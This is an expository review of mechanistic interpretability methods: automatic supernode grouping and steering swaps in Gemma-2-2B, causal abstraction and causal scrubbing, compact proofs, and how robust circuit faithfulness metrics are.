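Birardi and Paulo tested groups on a larger scale in a June 2026 version of their paper, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They form the groups automatically with a method called probe prompting. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program then measures each feature's activation at every token of these probes and assigns the feature a role based on the first of a fixed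 set of rules that it fits.

| Order | Role | Rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single word | The feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the probes and never on another. | Texas |
| 2 | "Say X" | The feature is in layer 7 or later and peaks almost only on function words such as "is", by a wide margin over content words. | Say (Austin) |
| 3 | Relationship | The feature's activity is spread over much of the probe. | (capital) related |
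| 4 | Concept | The feature is in layer 3 or earlier, or peaks on content words in at least half of the probes, or lacks the wide margin of rule 2. | Texas |

For the third rule, the program calculates (peak − mean) / peak for each probe and requires a median below 0.45. A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 6 scores 0.4 and counts as spread out. The program names a semantic feature after the content word where it is most active, and a "Say X" feature after a content word near the function word, usually the one that follows. It then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode if the role and the name are both stable across at least 60 percent of the probes.

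Anyone can trace why the rules put a feature in a group, which is harder with *ADAG*'s clustering or a language model's judgment. But the rules are still partly arbitrary. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot circuits, and when they clustered the same measurements without the rules, the best number of feature types was between 8 and 13, depending on the method, rather than four. Moving any one of the main thresholds by 10 percent changed the role of at most 1.5 percent of features, but they did not test how this affects the interventions. The rules also don't use edges, so features with the same name can have different inputs or effects.

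### Swapping one answer for another

The interventions try to replace one entity with another. In one example, Gemma is prompted for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, and without intervention it would answer "Indianapolis". Birardi and Paulo suppress the Indiana groups with a factor of −2 and add the Minnesota groups, taken from the graph of a prompt about a Minnesota city, with a factor of 20. The model then begins its answer with "St", for Saint Paul.

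A swap counts as successful if the target answer, or a recognizable part of it, appears in the model's continuation. This is lenient, since the answer can follow a word or two of nonsense. But the test is stricter than Ameisen and colleagues' in that the attention patterns can change. However, Birardi and Paulo seem to add each feature's contribution at every later layer, which can count effects twice.

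They ran the same swaps with two kinds of control. For the random sets, they picked as many features as the named groups had, from the same layers, but excluded features in any group for a relevant concept. For the influence-matched sets, they ignored the names and took the most influential features in the graph until the set's total influence equaled that of the named groups. The table gives the share of successful swaps.

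| Domain | Pairs | Named groups | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → state → capital | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Character → book → author | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Product → company → founder | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painting → painter → first name | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The named groups did far better in the first three domains. For paintings, the influence-matched control covered only 56 pairs. The named groups succeeded on 16.1 percent of these, and the difference could be due to chance. Some figures in the paper don't agree. One table gives 50.0 percent for the named groups in the products domain. Another gives 4.6 percent for random sets on the capitals before any search for better settings, although the best of several attempts can't have a lower success rate than the average attempt. Neither discrepancy is large enough to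 change the conclusion.

The random sets also removed the model's original answer, so its disappearance alone proves little. In the basic version of the experiment, they removed it about as often as the named groups did on capitals (83 percent against 93) and more often in the other three domains. For paintings, the rates were 74 percent for the random sets and 38 percent for the named groups. A strong enough disturbance stops the model from giving its usual answer, whichever features are changed. Removing "Austin" by suppressing a "Texas" group is therefore weak evidence for the label unless a similar random set leaves "Austin" in place. Replacing "Texas" with "California" and getting "Sacramento" is much better evidence, because a random disturbance rarely leads to one particular new answer.

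### How much the search for good settings contributes

The success rates for the named groups come from an extensive search. Each domain has three kinds of group, called fields, such as city, state and capital. For every pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of one, two or three fields and kept the best. When a combination failed at a factor of 20, they tried factors from 0.1 upward, then searched more finely in the range where the model's output began to change most sharply.

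| Domain | All three fields, factor 20 | Best fixed combination | Best combination for each pair | With search for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 31.5% | 43.6% (state + capital) | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 5.6% | 66.7% (book + author) | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% (company + founder) | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 3.3% | 6.7% (first name) | 13.3% | 18.9% |

A researcher who had to name one combination in advance would succeed on 43.6 percent of the capitals, compared with 72.8 percent when choosing among all seven. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the groups support a prediction, and it still far exceeds the controls. Neither control involved a choice among seven combinations. The random sets were tested at a range of strengths, with the best of three attempts counted, and the influence-matched sets were tested only at a range of strengths.

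The strength needed varied a good deal. Successful factors from the search clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, and raising the factor to 50, 100 or 200 made none of 80 near misses succeed. On a swap from Cleveland to Tulsa, a factor of 5 worked, but a factor of 20 made the model begin its output with a fragment of computer code. Because the strength is chosen to get the answer, a successful swap doesn't test whether the arrows in the diagram have the right sizes. By contrast, an interchange intervention involves no choice of strength, since it gives a component exactly the value it has on another input.

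In a chain from city to state to capital, changing the city should be enough, because the later steps depend on it. But swapping only the city groups worked for 8.3 percent of pairs, compared with 24.1 percent for the state groups. Adding the city to a swap of the state and capital lowered success from 43.6 to 31.5 percent. For books, adding the character to a swap of the book and author lowered it from 66.7 to 5.6 percent. The simple chain doesn't predict that changing the first link will interfere with changes to the later ones. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the first field encodes what the model reads rather than what it should produce. The original city is also still in the prompt, so the model may keep restoring it.

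Some failures show that a group's label is misleading. When the target was Kansas, one swap made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" group seems to stand for places in Kansas. Swapping only the company groups, from Windows to Oculus, should have led to the founder, Palmer Luckey, but it made the product name "Rift" likely. In both cases the features had a strong effect related to their label, but not the effect the diagram predicted.

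### Automatic and hand-made groups for Dallas

For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with hand-made ones. Their method puts 458 features into eight groups, while the public hand-made diagram has 21 features (22 according to the paper's appendix) in five groups. The automatic diagram has a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-made one. It was almost certain to score higher because it has more than twenty times as many features, and neither score depends on the grouping.

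The swaps are a better comparison. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to "Austin". In every swap, they used automatic groups to suppress the original state and varied only the features they added for Dallas.

| Added features | Successful swaps (of 49) | Average number added at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Hand-made groups | 38 | 4.0 |
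| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| 21 most influential features | 3 | 21 |
| Hand-made groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

A difference of two swaps is too small to show which grouping is better. But the hand-made groups did about as well with four features at a time as the automatic groups did with nearly a hundred, and smaller groups are much easier to inspect. The hand-made groups also needed less amplification, with a median factor of 2.0 against 4.1.

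The 100 most influential features slightly outnumbered those in the automatic groups and had more than twice their influence, yet they succeeded only six times. However, they were tested as a single set, while the named groups again had seven combinations to choose from. In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo used the automatic labels to divide the most influential features into fields and tried all the combinations. The success rate was then 69 percent for the top 100 and 82 percent, the same as the full method, for the top 200. They consider this run unfair because it used the labels, but it also shows that the benefit comes largely from being able to leave some features out.

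Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the result, because the shuffled groups also had seven combinations and a search over strengths, and they never succeeded. The paper's main text calls this the random control. The control is imperfect because the features it added had less than a third of the influence of those in the properly labeled sets. A stronger control would divide the most influential features into random fields and give them the same seven attempts.

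All four domains involve recalling facts in two steps, and all the experiments use one model and one set of transcoders. Birardi and Paulo didn't run the swaps with groups from another automatic method. Their results show that the names identify useful features, but not that these groups are better than, say, *ADAG*'s.

### Important together or acting as one

A successful group intervention shows that the members together affect the output, but not that they form one unit in the model, with the same inputs and the same effects. A "Texas" box could contain one feature that produces the whole effect and five that do nothing, or three features that represent the state's name and three that represent its location. Suppressing either box might remove "Austin" as reliably as suppressing a box of six similar features.

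Suppose that x_i is the effect of changing member i alone and that these effects add up. A group intervention measures only the total,

X = Σ x_i, summed over the n members.

The groups (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (12, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) both give 12. Changing single members would tell them apart at once. For large groups, a cheaper test is to change random halves. The average effect of a half is X/2 in both cases, but the standard deviation between halves is

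SD = (√n / 2) · s, with s² = Σ (x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1),

where x̄ is the average of the x_i. In the first group, every half has an effect of 6 and the SD is 0. In the second, a half has an effect of either 12 or 0, and the SD is 6.

Effects in a real model don't simply add up. If the answer changes only after the total effect passes a threshold, changing any half of a group may leave the answer the same even though all members do the same job. In that case, changing a half at twice the strength should work about as well as changing the whole group. Equal effects on the answer also don't show that members do the same job, because they can affect it through different paths. A full test would check whether the halves change the same later groups, and whether all members weaken together when researchers suppress an earlier group. Researchers could do the second check with existing experiments by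 plotting each member's activation instead of the group's total.

Researchers have only partly tested whether members of a group behave alike. Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature separately, but they did this to find the layers where the features have an effect, not to compare them. They also ablated single features on 20 prompts and reported one correlation for all pairs, without comparing members of the same supernode. Arora and colleagues found that changing one "say a capital" neuron was often enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state, which suggests that members of that group may differ a lot in importance.

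An experiment in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows why the members of a group are worth testing individually. Two features both promoted the word "green", so a researcher could easily put them in one "say green" box. One was connected to features about the color's hexadecimal code, and the other to features for naming colors in many languages. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The researchers reasoned that only the second could change the answer to "What is the color of grass?". The two features could share a box on some prompts, but not on prompts where only one of them affects the answer.

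Birardi and Paulo came closest to a test of unity when they tried to redirect questions about other products to Facebook's founder. Besides the full set of 67 features, they tried only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential ones, at factors from 20 to 200. None of these smaller sets succeeded, so no single top-ranked feature accounted for the full set's effect. If all 67 were interchangeable, ten of them at a factor of about 130 should match the full set at 20, but ten features failed at both 100 and 200. However, factors that high usually ruin the output anyway, and the most influential features aren't a random sample of the group. The experiment also tested no sets between 10 and 67 features, so half of the group might have been enough.

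Neither team reports splitting its groups into random halves. This would be a modest experiment with Birardi and Paulo's public code. Testing 20 random halves for each of the 40 successful Dallas swaps would take 800 runs, or 1,600 if each half were also tested at twice the strength.

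## When is a coarse diagram a correct summary of a finer one?

A box in a coarse diagram can safely omit any difference between its members that never affects what the diagram describes. The theory of causal abstraction turns this idea into a testable condition.

### Two routes to the same answer

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value in terms of the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations. One can treat a circuit diagram as a second causal model with far fewer variables.

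Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a high-level model is a faithful summary of a low-level one. One of their examples is a vote with 99 voters and two campaign ads. The high-level model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and keeps only each group's total. For the summary to be faithful, running an ad in the detailed model and adding up each group's votes must give the same totals as running the ad in the group model.

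Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply this requirement to neural networks. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2025. In simplified notation, the condition is

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)), for every intervention i under consideration.

L is the low-level model, and L_i is that model after an intervention i fixes some of its variables. Solve gives the resulting values of all the variables. The function τ translates low-level values into high-level ones, and ω translates i into an intervention on the high-level model H. The left side is the result of intervening and then summarizing, and the right side is the result of summarizing first.

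Constructive abstraction is the version closest to a grouped diagram. In it, τ computes each high-level variable from its own group of low-level parts. No part belongs to two groups, and some parts may belong to none.

### "State" as a variable

For the Dallas prompt, the high-level model could have three variables, with the city determining the state and the state determining the capital. The "Texas" box from the Dallas graph can't serve as the state variable on its own, because that variable must also be able to take other values, such as "California". The group of features representing the state therefore needs to include features for other states, which are mostly inactive on the Dallas prompt and so missing from its graph. It also needs a rule for reading off the variable's value, such as picking the state whose features are most active.

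To test the condition, a researcher runs the model on a prompt about Oakland, records the activations of the whole "state" group, and then runs the Dallas prompt with the group fixed at those activations. In the high-level model, the same intervention changes "state" from Texas to California, and the rule for capitals gives Sacramento. The condition holds for this intervention if the language model also answers "Sacramento".

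Lindsey and colleagues got this answer from Haiku when they swapped Texas for California, although they used steering rather than a strict interchange intervention. The swap is also only one of several interventions whose results the chain predicts.

| Change while the model processes the Dallas prompt | Answer according to the chain |
|---|---|
| "State" group takes its values from an Oakland prompt | Sacramento |
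| "State" group takes its values from a Houston prompt | Austin |
| "City" group takes its values from an Oakland prompt, and the rest of the model responds | Sacramento |
| "City" group takes its values from an Oakland prompt, and the "state" group stays fixed | Austin |

The last row tests whether the city affects the answer only through the state. Haiku has direct edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so this change would probably weaken "Austin" somewhat. If "Austin" remained the top answer, checking only the top answer would miss this direct effect.

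### The choice of interventions

A claim of causal abstraction depends on which interventions it covers. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an early definition, two unrelated models could count as exact summaries of each other if there was only one possible input and the only intervention was to change nothing. A diagram of one prompt that nobody has tested with interventions has much the same problem.

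Some interventions have no counterpart in the summary. In the voting example, nothing in the group model corresponds to changing only voter 3's vote. A grouped circuit can similarly predict the effects of changing whole boxes correctly but give no prediction for changing half a box. Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples summarizes an object's mass, speed and height by its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only the mass changes both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and height, which the summary omits. Beckers and Halpern get a valid summary by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities together.

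Steering often falls outside the condition too. Geiger and colleagues define the value of an intermediate group only for activations that some real input produces. If a researcher reverses the sign of the "Texas" features, the group has no value in the high-level model, so the condition doesn't apply. Steering a group can still show that the group matters, but it doesn't test whether the condition holds.

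### A label that fits every input and is still wrong

According to Geiger and colleagues, any grouping of this kind amounts to three operations: removing variables, merging variables, and merging values. These correspond roughly to pruning nodes, forming supernodes, and giving each supernode a simple label. Merging variables loses no information by itself, because the merged variable can keep the full list of its members' values. Merging values then loses information by treating different lists as the same.

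They illustrate the operations with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three neurons:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),  y₃ = x₁ + x₂.

The output is half the sum of the neurons y₁, y₂ and y₃. For the inputs 7 and 4, the neurons are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues remove y₃ by connecting the inputs directly to the output. They merge y₁ and y₂ into a single yes-or-no variable for whether the first number is larger. If it is, the summary outputs the first number, and otherwise the second.

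The summary gives the right output for every pair of numbers. The paper presents it as a correct abstraction, but it seems to fail the paper's own condition. For the inputs 4 and 9, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is 5. Inserting these values while the network processes 7 and 4 changes the answer to the question from yes to no, so the summary predicts an output of 4. The network outputs (0 + 5 + 11)/2 = 8.

The label is wrong because the network uses this group only for y₁ + y₂, the distance between the two numbers, and not to choose between them. If the label is "distance", the inserted value is 5 and the summary gives (5 + 7 + 4)/2 = 8, which is correct. The two neurons belong together under either label, and only an intervention shows which label is right.

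A group's average can also be a correct summary for one step and fail at the next. According to Beckers and Halpern, averages are exact for linear effects if every member of the first group has the same total effect on the second. Suppose one "Dallas" feature adds 2 to the first "Texas" feature and 1 to the second per unit of activation, while another adds 0 and 3. Both add 3 in total, so activations of (4, 0) and (0, 4) in the "Dallas" group both give the "Texas" group an average of 6. But the "Texas" features are at (8, 4) in the first case and (0, 12) in the second. If only the first "Texas" feature promotes "Austin", the group promotes "Austin" in the first case but not in the second, which is how the covariance error arises.

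### Measuring partial agreement

The condition either holds or it doesn't, but real summaries are usually only roughly right. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, in which researchers choose a way to compare the two results, a set of interventions with a probability for each, and a way to combine the comparisons into one number.

In one of their examples, the summary rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 36 + 59, it gives 30 + 50 = 80, while the true sum of 95 rounds down to 90. The summary is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. The earlier paper *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers et al., 2019) uses the largest error instead, which would be 10 here. Using the largest error catches rare but serious failures that an average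 can hide, but it can also make a summary that is nearly always right look bad.

The usual measure for neural networks is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

accuracy = matching outputs / interventions tried.

If 80 of 100 swaps of the "state" group give the predicted capital, the accuracy is 0.8. Some of these matches may be weak evidence that the diagram is correct. Suppose the prompts mention ten cities in Texas and ten in California, and a researcher tries all 400 combinations of an original prompt and a source prompt. In 200 of them, both cities are in the same state, so the diagram predicts no change. If the group had no influence on the answer, those 200 predictions would still be correct, and the accuracy would be 0.5. With one city from each of the 50 states, the accuracy for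 such a group would be only 0.02. Reporting accuracy separately for the swaps that should change the answer would avoid this problem.

Researchers can try every intervention on a very small network, but only a sample of them on a language model. Geiger and colleagues built a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model checks each pair, then compares the results. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs, but more than half a million ways to replace both intermediate results with values from other inputs. The network's output matches the high-level model's prediction in every case, as its designers intended.

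### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests whether the distinctions that a diagram leaves out matter. It replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if the diagram is right. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), describe it as an algorithm for testing claims about what information each part of a model carries and how the model combines it.

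On the Dallas prompt, the procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. Give the "state" group its values from a random prompt about another city in Texas, such as Houston.
2. Give the features for the word "capital" their values from a random prompt that also asks for a capital.
3. Give every part that the diagram leaves out its values from random prompts of any kind.

The full algorithm applies this recursively, from the output back to the input, so it intervenes on every connection. If the diagram is right, the model should still answer "Austin". A common score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

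recovered = (loss_random − loss_scrubbed) / (loss_random − loss_model).

Loss measures how bad the predictions are, and loss_random is the loss when the model's outputs are matched with the wrong prompts. For example, if the normal loss is 0.2, loss_random is 4.2 and the loss after scrubbing is 1.2, then the recovered share is (4.2 − 1.2) / (4.2 − 0.2), or 75 percent.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies its method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets are balanced. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a reader's notes on this work, the first hypothesis about repeated patterns recovered only 35 percent of the performance, and the revised hypothesis recovered 86 percent. One revision let the attention pattern compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The first hypothesis was a plausible summary, but it left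 out a distinction that the model used.

The same method could test a supernode. Labeling a group of features "Texas" implies that the group's activations on any prompt about Texas are interchangeable. But one of Haiku's "Texas" features is active on text about the state's law and government, so the group's activations might be very different on a prompt about a Texas court than on one about Houston. If inserting the court prompt's activations weakened "Austin", the label would omit a relevant difference. Researchers could also take each feature's value from a different Texas prompt. If this weakened "Austin" more than taking all the values from one prompt, the combination of values would matter, and a single label would be too coarse.

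Causal scrubbing penalizes a diagram for ignoring too much, but not for keeping too much. If a diagram treats every city as different, the "state" group can take its values only from other prompts about Dallas, so the model will probably still answer "Austin". A diagram that treats every prompt as different would pass automatically. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never changes a variable in the high-level model. It can show that Dallas and Houston are interchangeable in the "state" group, but it doesn't check that a switch to Oakland leads to Sacramento. Checking that requires interchange interventions between different states.

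### Can any network match any algorithm?

A coarse diagram can also pass an interchange intervention test when it is wrong. Suppose a model has memorized the capital for each city and never represents the state. If a researcher treats an entire layer as the "state" variable and replaces all its values with those from the Oakland prompt, the model will answer "Sacramento", because later layers receive information only from that prompt.

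A better test uses a source prompt with a different question, such as one asking for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. If the group carries only the state, the answer to the Dallas prompt should still be a capital, in this case "Sacramento". If the group also carries the question, the answer may be "Los Angeles".

A sufficiently complicated translation between activations and high-level variables can also produce a false pass on this test. It can identify the two prompts from their activations, compute the state itself, and then choose the activations that an actual prompt about California's capital would produce. The model then answers "Sacramento", but only because the translation did the step that the model was supposed to do.

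Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can match any algorithm if there are no limits on the translation between the two. Most researchers use linear translations because they assume that networks represent concepts linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require translations to be linear. Without that limit, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy.

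Geiger and colleagues had deliberately left linearity out of the theory because they worried that assuming it could rule out real structure. They treat the usefulness of any particular way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. This is reasonable for a general theory, but Sutter and colleagues' result means that interchange-intervention accuracy can't be the only test. Researchers also have to say how much freedom they had in choosing the translation.

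Linear translations have caused disputes too. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of a layer's activations so that interchange interventions in the new coordinates match a chosen algorithm. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such methods can create "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. It attributes the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

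A supernode normally has a very simple translation, a list of features and perhaps a threshold, so Sutter and colleagues' result is less of a concern for grouped diagrams. But researchers still choose the transcoder, the grouping, the layer range and the steering strength. Making these choices on one set of prompts and measuring accuracy on another would help.

### Several explanations can pass

Even an honest search may not lead to a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

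- Several circuits could reproduce the network's behavior.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network under causal tests.
- One algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

Two different algorithms can compute "exactly one of A and B is true" and give the same answers. The first checks whether at least one is true and whether both are true, then combines the results. The second checks for "A without B" and for "B without A". If the activations at some point in the network are identical in those two cases, the network can't be using the second algorithm from that point on. So interventions can sometimes rule out a candidate algorithm, but in Méloux and colleagues' networks more than one often remained.

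Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A diagram with one box for the place and another with separate boxes for city and state can both be correct, because the first may be a coarser version of the second. Geiger and colleagues note that an exact summary of an exact summary is itself exact. The ambiguity is more serious when two diagrams give different intermediate steps and neither summarizes the other.

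Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires explanations to pass several complementary tests, which would at least reduce the number of candidates. It's unclear how common the problem is in language models. They have far more parts that could fit an explanation, but their richer behavior also gives researchers more ways to tell candidates apart. Nobody can list all the candidates for a model of that size. A successful test of a grouped diagram is therefore better evidence that the model can be described this way than that the
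diagram shows the only mechanism in the model.

### Familiar and new inputs

A summary can also be accurate on the prompts used to build it but fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on balanced brackets and on code completion. They simplified the models' internal representations with methods such as clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on inputs similar to the training data than on inputs that differed systematically from it.

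The original model handled some of the new inputs that the simplified version didn't, but in other cases the simplified version did better. For example, suppose clustering replaces a model's internal state with the nearest of ten typical states, one for each depth of nested brackets from 1 to 10. At depth 12, the simplified version would act as if the depth were 10, even if the original could count further. But if the original made mistakes because its representation of depth 8 was slightly off, clustering could correct them. A diagram that leaves out such mistakes may therefore make the model seem more reliable than it is.

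Circuits in sparse models have both passed and failed this kind of test. Gao and colleagues used their nested-list circuit to correctly predict errors on very long lists. In the later critique, many of the pruned pronoun circuits failed on sentences that the full model usually got right.

More cities of the same kind would be a weak test of the Dallas diagram. A prompt about Kansas City, Missouri, would be more informative because the city's name contains the name of another state. If swaps involving that prompt failed, the diagram might still describe the original examples correctly, but the "state" group would have a narrower meaning than its label suggests.

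### Judging an explanation by the proof it allows

Compact proofs set a stricter standard because they must cover every input in the chosen set, not just a sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tests whether an explanation helps prove that a model performs well. A program called a verifier takes the model's weights and the explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A good explanation brings this minimum close to the real accuracy and keeps the calculation short.

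Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small one-layer transformers with no MLPs, which output the largest of K numbers. Suppose K is 4 and there are 64 possible numbers. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. An explanation might be that the model attends to the largest number and copies it. The verifier could then check that the larger number gets more attention in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. It would also have to put an upper bound on how much the smaller numbers could interfere with the output.

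The researchers wrote proofs using different amounts of understanding. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, and that a tighter guarantee indicates a more faithful explanation. Unlike causal scrubbing, this standard penalizes explanations that keep too much detail, because they make the proof longer. Explanations that leave out too much give a weak guarantee.

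A proof about a supernode could use one range for all its features instead of checking each one. Suppose a supernode has six features, and "Austin" needs at least 3 units of support from them to win. If every feature contributes between 0.9 and 1.1 units, the total is guaranteed to be at least 5.4. If the range is 0.1 to 1.9, the guaranteed total is only 0.6, even if the usual total is 6. The proof then has to check the features individually, which makes it longer.

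*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation, whatever method produced it, and cites two later papers that use them. Compact proofs are still far from ready for attribution graphs of language models. Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies, and their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into the model.

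The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identify is that small errors accumulate and have no structure that an explanation could describe. A proof has to assume that every error points in the worst direction. With 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the worst case is a total error of 100, although independent errors with random signs would typically add up to about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. This might make the method usable on larger models, but the method would no longer guarantee a minimum accuracy.

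## Do findings about a circuit change with the level of detail?

Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing the ablated model's performance with the full model's. The score depends on the circuit, but also on the units that make it up and on the ablation method.

### How an ablation score works

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a common version of the test. Each prompt has a corrupted partner that calls for a different answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with a plural verb, and "The key on the cabinet" with a singular one. The researchers run the model on the first prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries an activation from the second. The input to a node v is then

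input(v) = Σ z(u) over the edges u→v in the circuit + Σ z′(u) over all other edges into v,

where z(u) is the output of node u in this run and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. The score is the ratio that Arora and colleagues used for their neuron circuits, except that its baseline is the corrupted prompt instead of average activations. With m for performance, such as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones, it is

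faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(corrupted)] / [m(model) − m(corrupted)].

The choice of baseline alone can change a circuit's faithfulness score. If the full model performs at 0.6, the circuit at 0.5 and the corrupted prompt at −0.5, the faithfulness is 1.0/1.1, or 0.91. If a baseline of averages gives 0 instead and the circuit stays at 0.5, the faithfulness is 0.83. A score above 1 suggests that the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. Completeness and replacement scores, by contrast, come from the graph alone, without ablation.

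Many papers ablate nodes instead of edges. They replace the output of every node outside the circuit, so each remaining node keeps all its outgoing edges. Suppose a diagram has ten nodes in ten successive layers, connected by 12 arrows. Up to 45 edges can run between those nodes, and a node test keeps all of them, so it can't show whether the 12 arrows are enough. An edge test keeps only the 12, and its score may be higher or lower because the other edges can help or hurt performance.

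### One circuit, many scores

By 2024, researchers had published circuits for several simple tasks, mostly in small models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then tested Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit, which picks the right name in sentences about two people, changing one part of the test at a time.

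| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, but statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use sentences that name the recipient second instead of first | Higher |
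| Average the percentages for single prompts instead of dividing one average by another | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name, but some other tests gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. The version with edges and specific token positions, which Miller and colleagues consider closest to the original hypothesis, had a median score well above 100 percent.

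The choice in the last row of the table can have a large effect. Suppose the model scores the right name higher than the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3.5/4.1, or 85 percent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 500, gives 288 percent. The percentages for real prompts varied even more, and a few were in the tens of thousands. A circuit can match the model on average while falling far short of it on some prompts and far exceeding it on others.

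Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small model that has attention layers but no MLPs. It scored much better when the test replaced edges with averages than when it replaced them with activations from another prompt. It also scored poorly when the test kept only the token positions in the circuit's description, which suggests that the circuit also depends on computation at other positions.

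The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. The test replaced activations with ones from prompts about athletes in other sports, which introduced a wrong answer. The circuit was never right, although guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. This doesn't refute the original finding, because the researchers were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every part it needs.

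In most cases, no single way of replacing an activation is the right one. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Replacing its activation with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same on every prompt, so the circuit can leave the edge out. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three discovery methods against the circuit that includes the edge, although the methods replaced activations with those from another prompt. None recovered the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues adapted the two methods that didn't already work with edges, then tested all three against the circuit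 that leaves the edge out. All three recovered it perfectly.

For the Dallas prompt, what the circuit must include also depends on what replaces the activations outside it. If a researcher sets them to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model name a city at all. If the replacements come from the same question about Oakland, the rest of the model can supply that part, and the circuit only has to distinguish Texas from California. Both circuits could be correct, but they would explain different things.

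### Shared parts don't guarantee shared behavior

Another way to judge a circuit is to count how many parts it shares with one that people found by hand. Hanna and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that this can't replace an ablation test. They studied edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of corrupting each edge. Their graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and EAP scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. The circuits it finds share many nodes with hand-made ones but don't always work. On subject–verb agreement, they recovered none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they left out the edge from the input to the first MLP, which EAP scored too low and the other methods kept.

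Their improved method, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted prompt and the normal one. It found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's, and much more faithful on some tasks.

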